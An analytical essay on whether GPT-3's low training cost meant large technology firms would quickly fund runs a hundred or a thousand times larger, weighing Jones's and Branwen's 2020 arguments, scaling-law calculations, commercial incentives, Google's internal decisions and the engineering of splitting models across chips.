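Jones was thinking of richer organisations, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, such as buildings and machines. GPT-3's $5 million is one four-thousandth of one company's annual research and development budget, or a little over two hours of spending. Adding Jones's $10 million for labour brings the total to less than seven hours of spending.

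Jones also added the three firms' budgets together, for a rough total of $100 billion a year, and thought it entirely plausible that a project to scale GPT-3 up a hundredfold would get $1 billion or more. That is 1% of the combined budget, which no single executive controls. For one firm, $1 billion is 5% of its research spending, or 2.5% of research and capital spending together. Much of the capital spending was for warehouses and data centres for existing customers, so a firm couldn't redirect it to a language model without giving some of that up.

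Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, makes a better comparison. It was raising about $2 billion per round for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market than language models. This shows that investors would put billions into a single uncertain use of AI. But a round like that pays for years of engineers, vehicles and road tests, whereas the $5 million is for one computation.

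Branwen instead compared GPT-3's cost with that of government and big-science projects, and mocked the idea that a field could not afford projects costing "0.1 milli-Manhattan-Projects". The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion in 1946 dollars, or $22.6 billion in 2020 dollars by Branwen's inflation adjustments. GPT-3 cost about 0.22 thousandths of that, or 0.22 milli-Manhattan-Projects. The table below converts Branwen's other examples in the same way, and adds a column for a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute at the same price per operation, since that was the kind of project under discussion.

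| Compared with | Cost in 2020 dollars | GPT-3 ($5 million) | Run 100 times larger ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Waymo funding round | $2 billion | 1/400 | 25% |
| Superconducting Super Collider (cancelled in 1993) | $4.2 billion | 1/840 | 12% |
| Large Hadron Collider | $11.3 billion | 1/2,300 | 4.4% |
| One technology firm's research budget for a year | $20 billion | 1/4,000 | 2.5% |
| Manhattan Project | $22.6 billion | 1/4,500 | 2.2% |
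| Proposed next particle collider | $24 billion | 1/4,800 | 2.1% |
| ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France | More than $25 billion | Less than 1/5,000 | Less than 2% |
| Apollo programme | About $200 billion | 1/40,000 | 0.25% |

Another price index would shift the older figures by up to about a fifth, which hardly matters when the ratios are in the thousands. The Apollo row starts from the programme's cost at the time, about $25 billion. Jones gave $1 trillion for Apollo, which is the same share of today's economy rather than an inflation-adjusted cost. That figure is a measure of how large an effort a country could make if it wanted something badly enough. On that basis, GPT-3 cost 1/200,000 as much as the Apollo programme.

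One of Branwen's examples is Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess. IBM reportedly spent about $5 million on the final version in 1997. That is about $9 million in 2020 dollars, nearly twice the usual cost estimate for GPT-3.

Most of the other comparisons set one training run against whole programmes that lasted years and whose costs included staff, land and buildings. Counting the whole GPT-3 project would be fairer. On Jones's figure of $15 million for GPT-3's computing and labour, the Manhattan Project cost 1,500 times as much, instead of 4,500 times. If OpenAI or Microsoft had bought a $90 million cluster just for GPT-3, the ratio would be about 250. At any of these costs, a large firm or a government could have afforded GPT-3, and probably a model several times larger.

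Being able to afford something is a weak reason to buy it. A project the size of GPT-3 would take up 1/4,000 of a $20 billion research budget whether it was a good project or a bad one. Branwen cited ITER and the Superconducting Super Collider as examples of waste, so they show that governments sometimes spend billions with little result, not that a larger language model would have been worth the money. That depends on what people in 2020 could reasonably have expected the model to do. An organization with a large budget may also not be ready to act. Branwen doubted that a military Manhattan Project for AI was a serious prospect when, by Branwen's account, the American armed forces did not even let their programmers use the standard software for training neural networks.

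The comparisons are also less favorable for larger runs. At the same price per operation, a run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's would have cost $5 billion. That is more than the United States spent on the Super Collider before cancelling it, and a quarter of what Google, Amazon or Microsoft spent on research in a year.

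## The argument for a rapid scale-up, premise by premise

A firm that can afford a much larger model than GPT-3 may still never build one. Jones's post on LessWrong went beyond what firms could afford and forecast what they would do. The post is informal, and its argument is easier to judge as a list of premises:

1. More training compute keeps producing better models.
2. GPT-3 cost very little compared with the budgets of large technology firms.
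3. Those firms can quickly turn money into much larger training runs.
4. Someone with the money will see what a larger model could earn, and act.

Jones concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, within months.

The second and third premises are enough to establish a spending overhang, and the first makes it worth using. The forecast also needs the fourth, because the first three don't establish when anyone will use the overhang. Jones thought GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value on a transformative scale. In Jones's view, executives only had to stop treating language models as basic research and start judging them by how many quarters they would take to make a profit.

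A forecast that depends on four premises is less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent should have given the forecast a 41% chance.

### The constraints Jones considered

Jones listed seven things other than a lack of money that might get in the way, and answered most of them briefly.

| Possible constraint | The difficulty | Jones's reply |
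|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to fail near 10,000 petaflop/s-days | They tested passages of 1,024 tokens, and longer ones might go further, unless Jones had misunderstood them |
| Passage length | GPT-3 reads 2,048 tokens at once, and with its basic design the cost rises with the square of the length | None; Jones thought models that read whole novels at once unlikely |
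| Data | A run 1,000 times larger needs about 10 trillion tokens | The world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words |
| Networking | Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500 | New algorithms could probably get round this, but testing them might take longer than months |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | Nvidia could make more, but hardly within months |
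| Competition | If many firms build similar models, none makes much profit | Replacing human work would reward many firms |
| Running costs | A model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 for each page it writes | $2 is still cheap compared with a person |

The replies on networking and chips weaken Jones's own conclusion. By Jones's figures, a single run a hundred times larger would need as many chips as Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, and Jones expected several firms to attempt one. Jones admitted that neither problem was likely to be solved within months. The third premise is therefore much more plausible over a few years than over the period Jones forecast.

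Jones overestimated running costs. The estimate of $2 per page assumes that a model trained with 1,000 times the compute has 1,000 times the parameters. Under the rule OpenAI followed for GPT-3, it would have only about 150 times as many, and a page would cost about 30 cents.

### Beyond a thousand times GPT-3

Jones thought that technology firms could plausibly pay for runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's in the very near term. The largest would take a million petaflop/s-days and cost $1 billion. (These are round numbers, since a million petaflop/s-days is only about 275 times GPT-3's compute.)

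After that, Jones thought, further growth in spending would depend on whether the resulting model was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, which Jones found plausible. If it was, more investment would follow in the usual way, until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world's output. That leaves room for spending to grow by another factor of 1,000, to about $1 trillion for one model. Jones doubted that existing markets could raise so much and expected competition to reduce profits first, but governments might provide the money, or firms that AI had made far richer than any today.

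In a more extreme version, the model can design better algorithms and chips. In that case, Jones expected something like Paul Christiano's scenario in which the world economy doubles in four years. But if a model 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 cannot compete with people, Jones expected progress to fall back to the pace of Moore's law.

The first step in this sketch requires much more faith than the later ones, because someone has to pay for a hundredfold or thousandfold scale-up before anyone knows what it will produce. Once a model earns money, its profits are a reason to build the next one.

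### Branwen's doubt about the fourth premise

*The Scaling Hypothesis* accepts the first three premises, but Branwen doubted that anyone would attempt a rapid scale-up. The essay estimates that models with trillions of parameters would need only thousands of GPUs and perhaps $10 million to $100 million. It also supports the first premise with an argument that does not depend on extending a curve.

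Branwen argued that a neural network learns the easiest thing that works. A small network trained on a few sums can memorise the answers, which takes less room than learning how to add. But a large collection of web text contains too many sums to memorise. With enough examples and a large enough network, a general method of addition becomes the easier way to predict them all. Branwen expected the same to happen with logic, cause and effect, and the ability to pick up a new task from a prompt. Experiments with the video game CoinRun show a similar pattern. Programs trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to solve new ones.

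Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is the view that scaling is nearly all there is to intelligence. On this view, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone building it in.

According to Branwen, other laboratories lacked the conviction to scale up. Google Brain was too practical for such a speculative project. DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by working out the brain's algorithms one at a time, and enlarged a system only after finding a good design for it. OpenAI had no patron as rich as DeepMind's and could not have beaten DeepMind by the same methods, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

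By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3's announcement, nobody had published a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3. Branwen's comparison excluded models that use only a few of their parameters for each token. The lack of larger models is consistent with Branwen's account, but also with other laboratories having sound reasons to wait. In 2025 Branwen added a note to the essay that answered "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

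### How far the loss would fall

The first premise is the one that anybody could check with numbers in 2020. Brown and colleagues had fitted a curve to the training of GPT-3 and its smaller versions. With $C$ for training compute in petaflop/s-days,

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives a loss of 1.73. The table extends the curve to larger runs, with the matching perplexity in the last column.

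| Compute compared with GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100 times | 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

A hundredfold increase in compute thus lowers the loss by 20%, and a thousandfold increase by 28%. How much a 20% reduction matters depends on how much earlier reductions improved the models. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that GPT-3 halved the loss of GPT-2, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what a further 30% would bring.

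The halving comes from mistakenly comparing bits with nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10 on text like its training data, and Branwen converted this into a loss by taking the base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits. The 1.73 for GPT-3 is in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) lists the same fit and states that its losses are in nats per token. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of only 2.30.

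A formula from Kaplan and colleagues for the loss of a fully trained model with $N$ parameters confirms this. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, it gives

$$L = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{1.5 \times 10^{9}}\right)^{0.076} \approx 2.30$$

GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's (1.73, down from 2.30). This figure is approximate because OpenAI measured the two models on slightly different text. On the Penn Tree Bank, where the text was the same, the loss fell by 16%.

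The correction strengthens the case for scaling. On Branwen's figures, even a thousandfold increase in compute would bring a much smaller improvement than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. After the correction, a hundredfold increase brings nearly as large a proportional improvement as that step, and a thousandfold increase brings a slightly larger one. Anyone impressed by GPT-3's new abilities therefore had reason to expect another change of that size.

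All of this assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which it cannot do forever, because text is partly unpredictable and this sets a floor under the loss. Henighan and colleagues trained similar networks on images, video and mathematics problems and found that the loss followed a power law plus a constant, which they took as an estimate of the floor. For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, their fit gives a loss of about 3.16 at one petaflop/s-day, of which 3.13 is the constant, so more compute could hardly lower the loss. They could not estimate the constant for language, even with GPT-3's results, so nobody knew how far away the floor was.

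Power laws have held up well over the ranges people have tested. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that loss still falls approximately as a power of compute in language models that predict one token at a time, as GPT-3 does.

### The predicted breakdown near 10,000 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's own research gave a more specific reason to doubt the table. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their trends would break down at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones was forecasting runs with a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

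The calculation starts from a conflict between two of their results. Their rule for spending extra compute favours larger models, and the amount of training text grows only as about $C^{0.27}$. But a large model trained on too little text tends to overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of that text that don't help it predict other text. To keep overfitting under control, the text has to grow as about $C^{0.54}$. With a hundred times the compute, the text grows 3.5-fold under the first rule and 12-fold under the second. A developer who follows the first rule will eventually have too little text for the model, even if no passage is used twice.

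To find out when, one can work out the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted this as

$$L = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

for $D$ tokens, and put the text used in compute-efficient training at about $D = 2 \times 10^{10} \times C^{0.27}$. Substituting the second formula into the first gives a limit of about $2.12 \times C^{-0.026}$. Their compute law, meanwhile, predicts a loss of about $2.66 \times C^{-0.050}$. The prediction starts out above the limit but falls faster, and the two meet when

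$$2.66 \times C^{-0.050} = 2.12 \times C^{-0.026}, \quad \text{so} \quad C \approx 10^4$$

Beyond this point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the training text allows, so at least one of the formulas must fail by then.

The loss at the crossing is about 1.7 nats, almost exactly what the fit gives for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this might be the lowest loss achievable on language, where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. If they were right, GPT-3 was already close to the best that a model of its kind could do, and a run a hundred times larger would have been mostly wasted.

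The crossing point is very uncertain because the two lines are nearly parallel, so a slight tilt in either one moves it a long way. Kaplan and colleagues warned that it could be ten times higher or lower. Elsewhere in their paper, they give the amount of text used in efficient training as $4 \times 10^{10} \times C^{0.26}$, which moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days. Even that is less than 30 times GPT-3's compute.

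Branwen replied to the objection in the comments under Jones's post, saying that the crossing could be anywhere from 10⁴ to 10⁶ petaflop/s-days and that the higher values were more likely because GPT-3 was still on the curve. GPT-3 was also trained on passages twice as long as those used for the models in the earlier study, which gave it more to learn from and had probably moved the crossing further away.

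The first part of this reply is weak. GPT-3 used less compute than the predicted breakdown point, so it should have been on the curve whether or not the prediction was right. Its results ruled out only the low end of the predicted range. The point about longer passages, which Jones had also raised, is better, but neither of them had a measurement of how much difference it made. Even 10⁶ petaflop/s-days is less compute than a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's would need.

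A few months later, Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in models of small images, and still did not know how to resolve it. They suggested that larger models learn more from each passage until they reach the limit set by the text. Near the crossing, the compute curve would then bend to follow that limit, and the best split between model size and text might change. On this view, scaling would slow but not stop, and developers would need much more data than the first rule implies. In 2022, a new fit in which training text grows about as fast as model size removed the conflict.

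### Lower loss and useful ability

Firms pay for what a model can do, so a falling loss is not enough to support the first premise. Kaplan and colleagues compared falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades even though the growth rate doesn't show which inventions lie behind it. A smooth fall in loss might similarly hide sudden changes in ability.

Branwen argued that the last small reductions in loss matter most. Early in training, a model improves quickly by learning which letters and words are common. Later improvements are tiny on average because they concern rare cases that require some understanding. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Janelle in which the next pronoun could be "he" or "she". Any reader would notice the difference between a model that always gets such pronouns right and one that guesses, but their average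 losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to generate small images, then trained them further to classify photographs. Larger networks made fewer classification mistakes, following a smooth power law, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. So the last reductions in loss came with useful gains, at least for images.

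"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reports results on mathematics that are less encouraging for the strong scaling hypothesis. The researchers trained networks of several sizes on computer-generated problems and tested them on harder problems than any in the training set. Larger networks did better on the hard problems, but only as much as their lower training loss would suggest. Two networks of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well, so size gave no separate advantage on problems harder than those in the training set.

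The loss that would count as human-level is also uncertain. Branwen guessed, from patchy results on other tests, that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which would put human performance at a loss of 0.86. On GPT-3's curve, a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach that, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in the target greatly changes the compute required. If the human level were 1.0, a model would need only about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute.

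Another comparison suggests that GPT-3 already predicted text about as well as people do. The same essay gives human performance as about 0.7 bits per character, and cites an older estimate of 0.6 to 1.3. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token equals 2.5 bits per token, or about 0.58 bits per character at the average of 4.3 characters per token in the text that Kaplan and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different text. But if GPT-3 did match people at prediction while failing at five-digit sums, then reaching human-level loss is weak evidence that a model has human abilities.

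After GPT-3, it was reasonable to expect larger models to have some new abilities, but the curves did not support Jones's further suggestion that a model 1,000 times larger might outperform people across much of the economy. Branwen knew of nobody who had made quantitative predictions of GPT-3's abilities. In December 2020, almost no researcher was willing to say publicly what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

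### Jones's view nine months later

In the spring of 2021, a reader asked Jones about the forecast. Google had published a model with many more parameters than GPT-3, but nobody had announced a training run that used close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

Jones now considered the post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. Jones still thought there was a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period that "months" could reasonably cover, but that a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

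Jones traced part of the error to the fourth premise. GPT-3 had changed Jones's mind so much that Jones dropped everything to work on AI safety, and Jones wrote the post assuming that others would react similarly. Jones knew of nobody else who had done the same, even among people already worried about AI.

Jones still accepted the rest of the argument. AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, so Jones continued to believe in an overhang of several orders of magnitude. Persuading the people who controlled those budgets had proved much harder than Jones expected. Branwen had said something similar in 2020. Jones added, "I am not unhappy about this."

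## Whether low budgets showed neglect or reasonable doubt

Jones had found that the people who controlled large research budgets were hard to persuade. They may never have taken scaling seriously, or they may have considered it and found the returns too uncertain. One convincing demonstration could lead rich firms to spend very quickly if they had overlooked the idea, but firms with good reasons to hold back would spend only as those reasons weakened.

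### Google had the means

A commenter under Jones's post objected that "Google/DeepMind aren't stupid" and wondered why, if a much larger model was such a bargain, Google had not trained one already, perhaps in secret. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and GPT-2 had already attracted attention in 2019. Google also had data centres on a scale few companies could match and had been designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, for years, as its co-founder Brin (2025) recalled in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford.

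Branwen agreed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, but concluded that they lacked the conviction to use them. This is the neglect view, and it doesn't require anyone to have rejected scaling outright. Another commenter compared the laboratories with carmakers, who could have seen for 15 years that electric cars were the future and still switched to them slowly. Branwen replied that the carmakers had always thought that future was far enough away that a minor research programme would do for now.

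Other commenters defended the firms' caution. One could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for. It probably cost much more to run than the program that suggests text in Gmail, and the extra accuracy might be worth little. Few people at Google could approve spending $15 million, and at least one of them would have to believe there was a large market. Branwen suggested search and advertising, where GPT-3 could summarise web pages and ads in a form that Google's existing systems could use. He thought this should be worth billions. But Google Search already used BERT, a much smaller language model, so GPT-3 was worth only what it would add over BERT, and nobody in the discussion had a figure for that.

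Branwen followed this research closely and still had doubts before GPT-3, which also supports the view that low budgets reflected reasonable doubt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists further worries about whether predicting text could lead to intelligence: it might require more text than exists, vastly larger models, or a different design altogether. An executive could reasonably have shared these doubts before May 2020. GPT-3's results then resolved some of them, so it is fairer to accuse firms of neglect for what they did afterwards.

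### Profits that competitors could remove

A firm might believe that a larger model would work and still expect to earn little from it. When several firms sell nearly identical products, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of supply, which economists call commoditisation. Jones pointed out that drug companies can spend heavily on research because patents keep copies off the market, whereas trained models have no such protection. A rival can read the published description and train its own model. Several organisations had done this after GPT-2, and Branwen noted that hobbyists had done it twice with free computing time from Google.

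GPT-3 did not stay unique for long either. Branwen's May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reports that several organisations had built their own equivalents and that Facebook was releasing one publicly. David Luan, who had led engineering at OpenAI and then co-led Google Brain, later predicted in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that Meta's next models would squeeze companies that sold only general-purpose models. Luan had a stake in this, since his own company sold agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Still, anyone who planned to sell access to a model had good reason to fear commoditisation. Google had less reason to hold back on those grounds, because it could use a model to improve products that already made money.

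### A billion-dollar result at next year's price

A firm that expects a large model to be profitable may still do better by training it later. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 16 months. A result that costs $1 billion today then gets cheaper for two reasons over the next 12 months:

- hardware: $2^{12/30} \approx 1.32$
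- methods: $2^{12/16} \approx 1.68$
- both together: $1.32 \times 1.68 \approx 2.22$

$$\frac{\$1\ \text{billion}}{2.22} \approx \$450\ \text{million}$$

Waiting a year saves about $550 million. Training the model now pays only if having it a year earlier is worth more than that.

Each further year of waiting saves less, about $250 million in the second year and about $110 million in the third. If a year's lead is worth $200 million, the firm should wait two years and then train the model for about $200 million. During those two years, an outsider could not tell the firm from one that did not believe in scaling.

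The hardware figure in this example is an assumption. The 16 months come from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They looked for the least compute that would train a network to match AlexNet at recognising images, and found that by 2019 it was 44 times less than AlexNet had used in 2012. Part of that gain comes from AlexNet having trained for longer than it needed to. Measured from a shorter training run, the gain would be 30-fold, which raises next year's price to only about $470 million. A bigger uncertainty is whether methods for language models were improving as fast as methods for image recognition. If they weren't improving at all, cheaper hardware alone would still save about $240 million.

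Brin said that over the last decade or so algorithmic progress had outpaced even the scaling of compute and data. He compared it with simulating how large numbers of bodies move under one another's gravity, where better algorithms had contributed more than Moore's law. But he offered no measurements for AI, and the early figures don't support his claim. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, far more than the 44-fold gain in efficiency. The decision to wait, though, depends more on the price of computing than on the size of the largest runs, and Hernandez and Brown's rate of efficiency gain is faster than any usual estimate of how quickly hardware gets cheaper.

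Waiting also has a disadvantage that the example leaves out. Methods improve because people train models and learn from them. According to Luan's interview, much of what a laboratory learns at the largest scale never appears in a paper. A firm that waits will get the published improvements for free but miss the rest, and if every firm waits, there will be fewer improvements to copy.

The value of waiting can explain why nobody trained a billion-dollar model in 2020, but it is a poor explanation for why Google did not train a $50 million one. A run with ten times GPT-3's compute would have cost about $50 million that year. Waiting a year would have saved about $27 million, an amount Google spent on research every twelve hours.

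### The trillion-dollar bet

A commenter asked Jones whether there was more than a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, at least for the next five years. The commenter added that competitors would catch up eventually, and the first firm might not earn enough in the meantime to pay for its compute. Jones accepted that the chance was at least 30%, but thought a firm that believed this would still be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology.

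Taken literally, this is a $1 billion stake with an expected return of $700 billion. The bet would break even at odds of one in a thousand. But Jones was comparing a run now with no run at all, and the firm could also train the same model next year for $450 million. The extra $550 million buys only a head start. Let $p$ be the chance that the run succeeds, $V$ the total profit if it does, and $s$ the extra share of that profit that the firm gets by being a year earlier. Running now is better if

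$$p \times s \times V > \$550\ \text{million}$$

The table shows how large $s$ has to be.

| Chance of success | Share needed if success is worth $1 trillion | Share needed if success is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 1% | 5.5% | Never pays |

Jones's conclusion holds even when success is unlikely, provided the technology would be worth a trillion dollars. But a cautious firm could reasonably decline to invest if the likely result is a better search engine and better-targeted ads worth $10 billion.

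Jones's 70% was also a generous estimate of the chance that one particular billion-dollar model would transform the economy, because it was simply what remained after allowing for the chance that Google was right. Scaling could eventually work even if the first such model disappointed. A firm that accepts every 1% chance at a trillion dollars will also soon run out of money, because a $20 billion research budget covers only 20 bets of $1 billion a year, and supporters of fusion or quantum computing can make similar claims.

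The head start is worth most when rivals are slow to follow. If several firms scaled up within months, as Jones forecast, $s$ would be close to zero, and the first firm would have paid an extra $550 million for something its competitors would soon have too. But if most rivals neglected scaling because they did not believe in it, as Branwen thought, a firm that did could stay ahead for years.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have thought that his company's lead depended on Google's inattention. According to the blog post *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), Altman said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, three years after GPT-3.

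### How Google Brain shared out its chips

The absence of larger models in 2020 fits both neglect and reasonable doubt. Evidence from inside the firms would distinguish them better. If the firms had reasonable doubts, someone should have estimated the costs and returns of a large run, and someone with the authority to approve it should have declined. If they neglected the idea, there would be no such estimate, or managers would have rejected requests without looking into them.

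Luan's insider account fits neither explanation neatly. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, he worried every day that Google would do it first. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017. When Luan later led Google's work on language models, he learned that Google hadn't built one because of how Google Brain allocated chips. Researchers received credits and used them to buy chip time at prices set by supply and demand, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. Luan believed that Google would have destroyed OpenAI if its managers had given Shazeer half of the company's TPUs.

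If Luan is right, at least one leading researcher at Google believed in scaling, and the firm never weighed up a giant model and rejected it. Google went without one by default, because its credit market was designed for many small projects. This is closer to neglect than to doubt, since executives could have overruled the market. Luan's account is convenient for him, because he had helped OpenAI win by concentrating its resources. But he also admitted that OpenAI's own belief in scale became clear only once results came in, which makes it harder to blame others for doubting earlier.

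Brin was blunter about Google's mistakes. He said the company "underinvested" after publishing the transformer in 2017 and did not take it as seriously as it should have. He also said it was "too scared" to offer chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. The first statement supports the neglect view, but the second describes a deliberate, perhaps overcautious, judgement about risk to the company's reputation. Brin was speaking in December 2025, after the technology had succeeded, when it was easy to remember it as having deserved more money.

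OpenAI is hard to explain on the neglect view. It believed in scaling more than anyone, yet it did not follow GPT-3 with a model a hundred times larger either. Branwen complained in 2021 that it was resting on its laurels while it turned into a software business. OpenAI had far less money than Google, so belief in scaling may still have mattered, but it was not enough to produce such a model.

### Larger models before ChatGPT

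Google and DeepMind changed course well before the public took an interest. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, DeepMind and Google Brain were giving priority to scaling by May 2022. Their new language models included DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM, both with more parameters than GPT-3. Branwen thought DeepMind had changed course fairly quickly, judging by when it seemed to have started on Gopher, and that Google Brain had been somewhat slower.

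This timing favours the doubt view, at least for DeepMind. It started a very large model soon after seeing GPT-3's results, as a sceptic would after seeing good evidence. The timing also shows that Branwen's check in October 2020, when no comparable model had appeared, came too early to be very informative, because five months is a short time to plan, train and publish a model of that size.

Google still did not let the public use its best models. In May 2022 Branwen predicted that the largest firms would remain too afraid of bad publicity to do so, and would use their models behind the scenes to rank search results or answer questions. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use through a web page. Fortune (2023), citing an internal memo, reported that Google then told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. A Google spokesperson said the company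 was still testing its technology for usefulness and safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later merged Google Brain with DeepMind and, by Branwen's account, told DeepMind to focus on a competitor to ChatGPT.

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is weak evidence about whether Google believed in scaling in 2022, because the company was already training very large models. ChatGPT changed how much risk Google would accept in releasing them and how much of its other research it would give up.

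### What ChatGPT revealed

In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen called the failed prediction about public release the most important one in the essay and described ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into spending far more on space. Branwen did not regret the error, because such moments are impossible to predict. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of a model OpenAI already had, with a more convenient interface, and nobody inside or outside the company foresaw how popular it would be.

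On that account, ChatGPT provided new information. The commenter who could not think of a large market for GPT-3 had identified a real uncertainty that even OpenAI had not resolved two and a half years later. Executives who doubted the demand were not ignoring a known fact. Branwen, who had accused them of lacking vision, did not foresee the demand either.

The argument for neglect is that demand for a conversational program existed before November 2022, and Google could have measured it by letting some people try one. Google already had LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. OpenAI had let outsiders use GPT-3 since the summer of 2020, and Branwen's follow-up recalls that samples of its writing amazed people for months. Nobody could have known that ChatGPT would be such a success, but a firm with Google's resources could have learned much earlier that many people wanted something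 like it.

Low budgets can show both reasonable doubt, given what firms knew, and neglect of what they could have learned cheaply. Doubt is a good defence of Google's refusal to spend a billion dollars on a single model in 2020. It is a much weaker defence of Google's failure to try a $50 million model or a small public trial, since either would have reduced the uncertainty that made the larger sum hard to justify. Google had more to lose from a trial than OpenAI did, because a chatbot that gave foolish answers could damage a trusted search engine, but Google could have reduced that risk by limiting the trial and putting warnings on it.

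Google's caution may have been reasonable even though ChatGPT succeeded, because a bad bet can still win. Brin told the same Stanford audience that he had tried to commercialise Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, before it was cheap or polished enough. A policy of moving faster would have helped Google with chatbots but made its mistake with Glass worse.

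## Engineering and supply barriers to very large runs

If a large technology firm had given one team $500 million to train a language model in the summer of 2020, the team would have had a hundred times what GPT-3's training cost, but it could not have bought a hundred times as much training within months. Chips that share a model lose time exchanging results, and a larger cluster breaks down more often. The team would also have needed more chips than Nvidia had ready, and a building with enough electricity to run them.

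### Splitting one model among many chips

Training GPT-3 takes far more memory than its 700 gigabytes of parameters, because the algorithm also keeps a record of recent adjustments to each parameter. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports that saving a trillion-parameter model with these records took 13.8 terabytes, or about 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate GPT-3 needs 2.4 terabytes, which would fill 76 V100s or 31 of the newer A100s before they stored any intermediate results. Developers therefore have to divide both the model and the training text among chips.

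The simplest method, data parallelism, divides the text among groups of chips. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own passages. The groups then average their calculated adjustments so that all the copies stay the same. They do this only once per batch, the set of passages the model processes between adjustments. But there cannot be more groups than passages in a batch, and GPT-3's batch had 1,536.

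Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the network across several chips, each of which multiplies part of the same matrix. The chips have to combine their partial results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass. This is practical only over the very fast links inside a server, which usually holds eight chips.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Each chip passes its results only to the next, so slower links between servers are good enough. But chips at the end of the pipeline are idle when a batch starts, and chips at the beginning are idle when it ends. If the pipeline has $p$ stages and $m$ passages move through it one after another, the batch takes $m + p - 1$ steps, and each chip is idle for $p - 1$ of them.

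For a model the size of GPT-3, Narayanan and colleagues used 96 chips per copy, arranged in 12 stages of 8. A cluster of 1,536 chips holds 16 copies. If a batch contains 1,536 passages, each copy handles 96 of them, and the batch takes 96 + 12 − 1 = 107 steps. On 147,456 chips, each copy would handle a single passage, which would still take 12 steps to pass through all the stages. The larger cluster has 96 times as many chips, but it would process the batch only about nine times as fast, even if communication took no time.

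Larger batches reduce the time chips sit idle, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves each update to the model very little. Narayanan and colleagues also reduced idle time by giving each chip several short groups of consecutive layers instead of one long group, though this requires more communication between chips.

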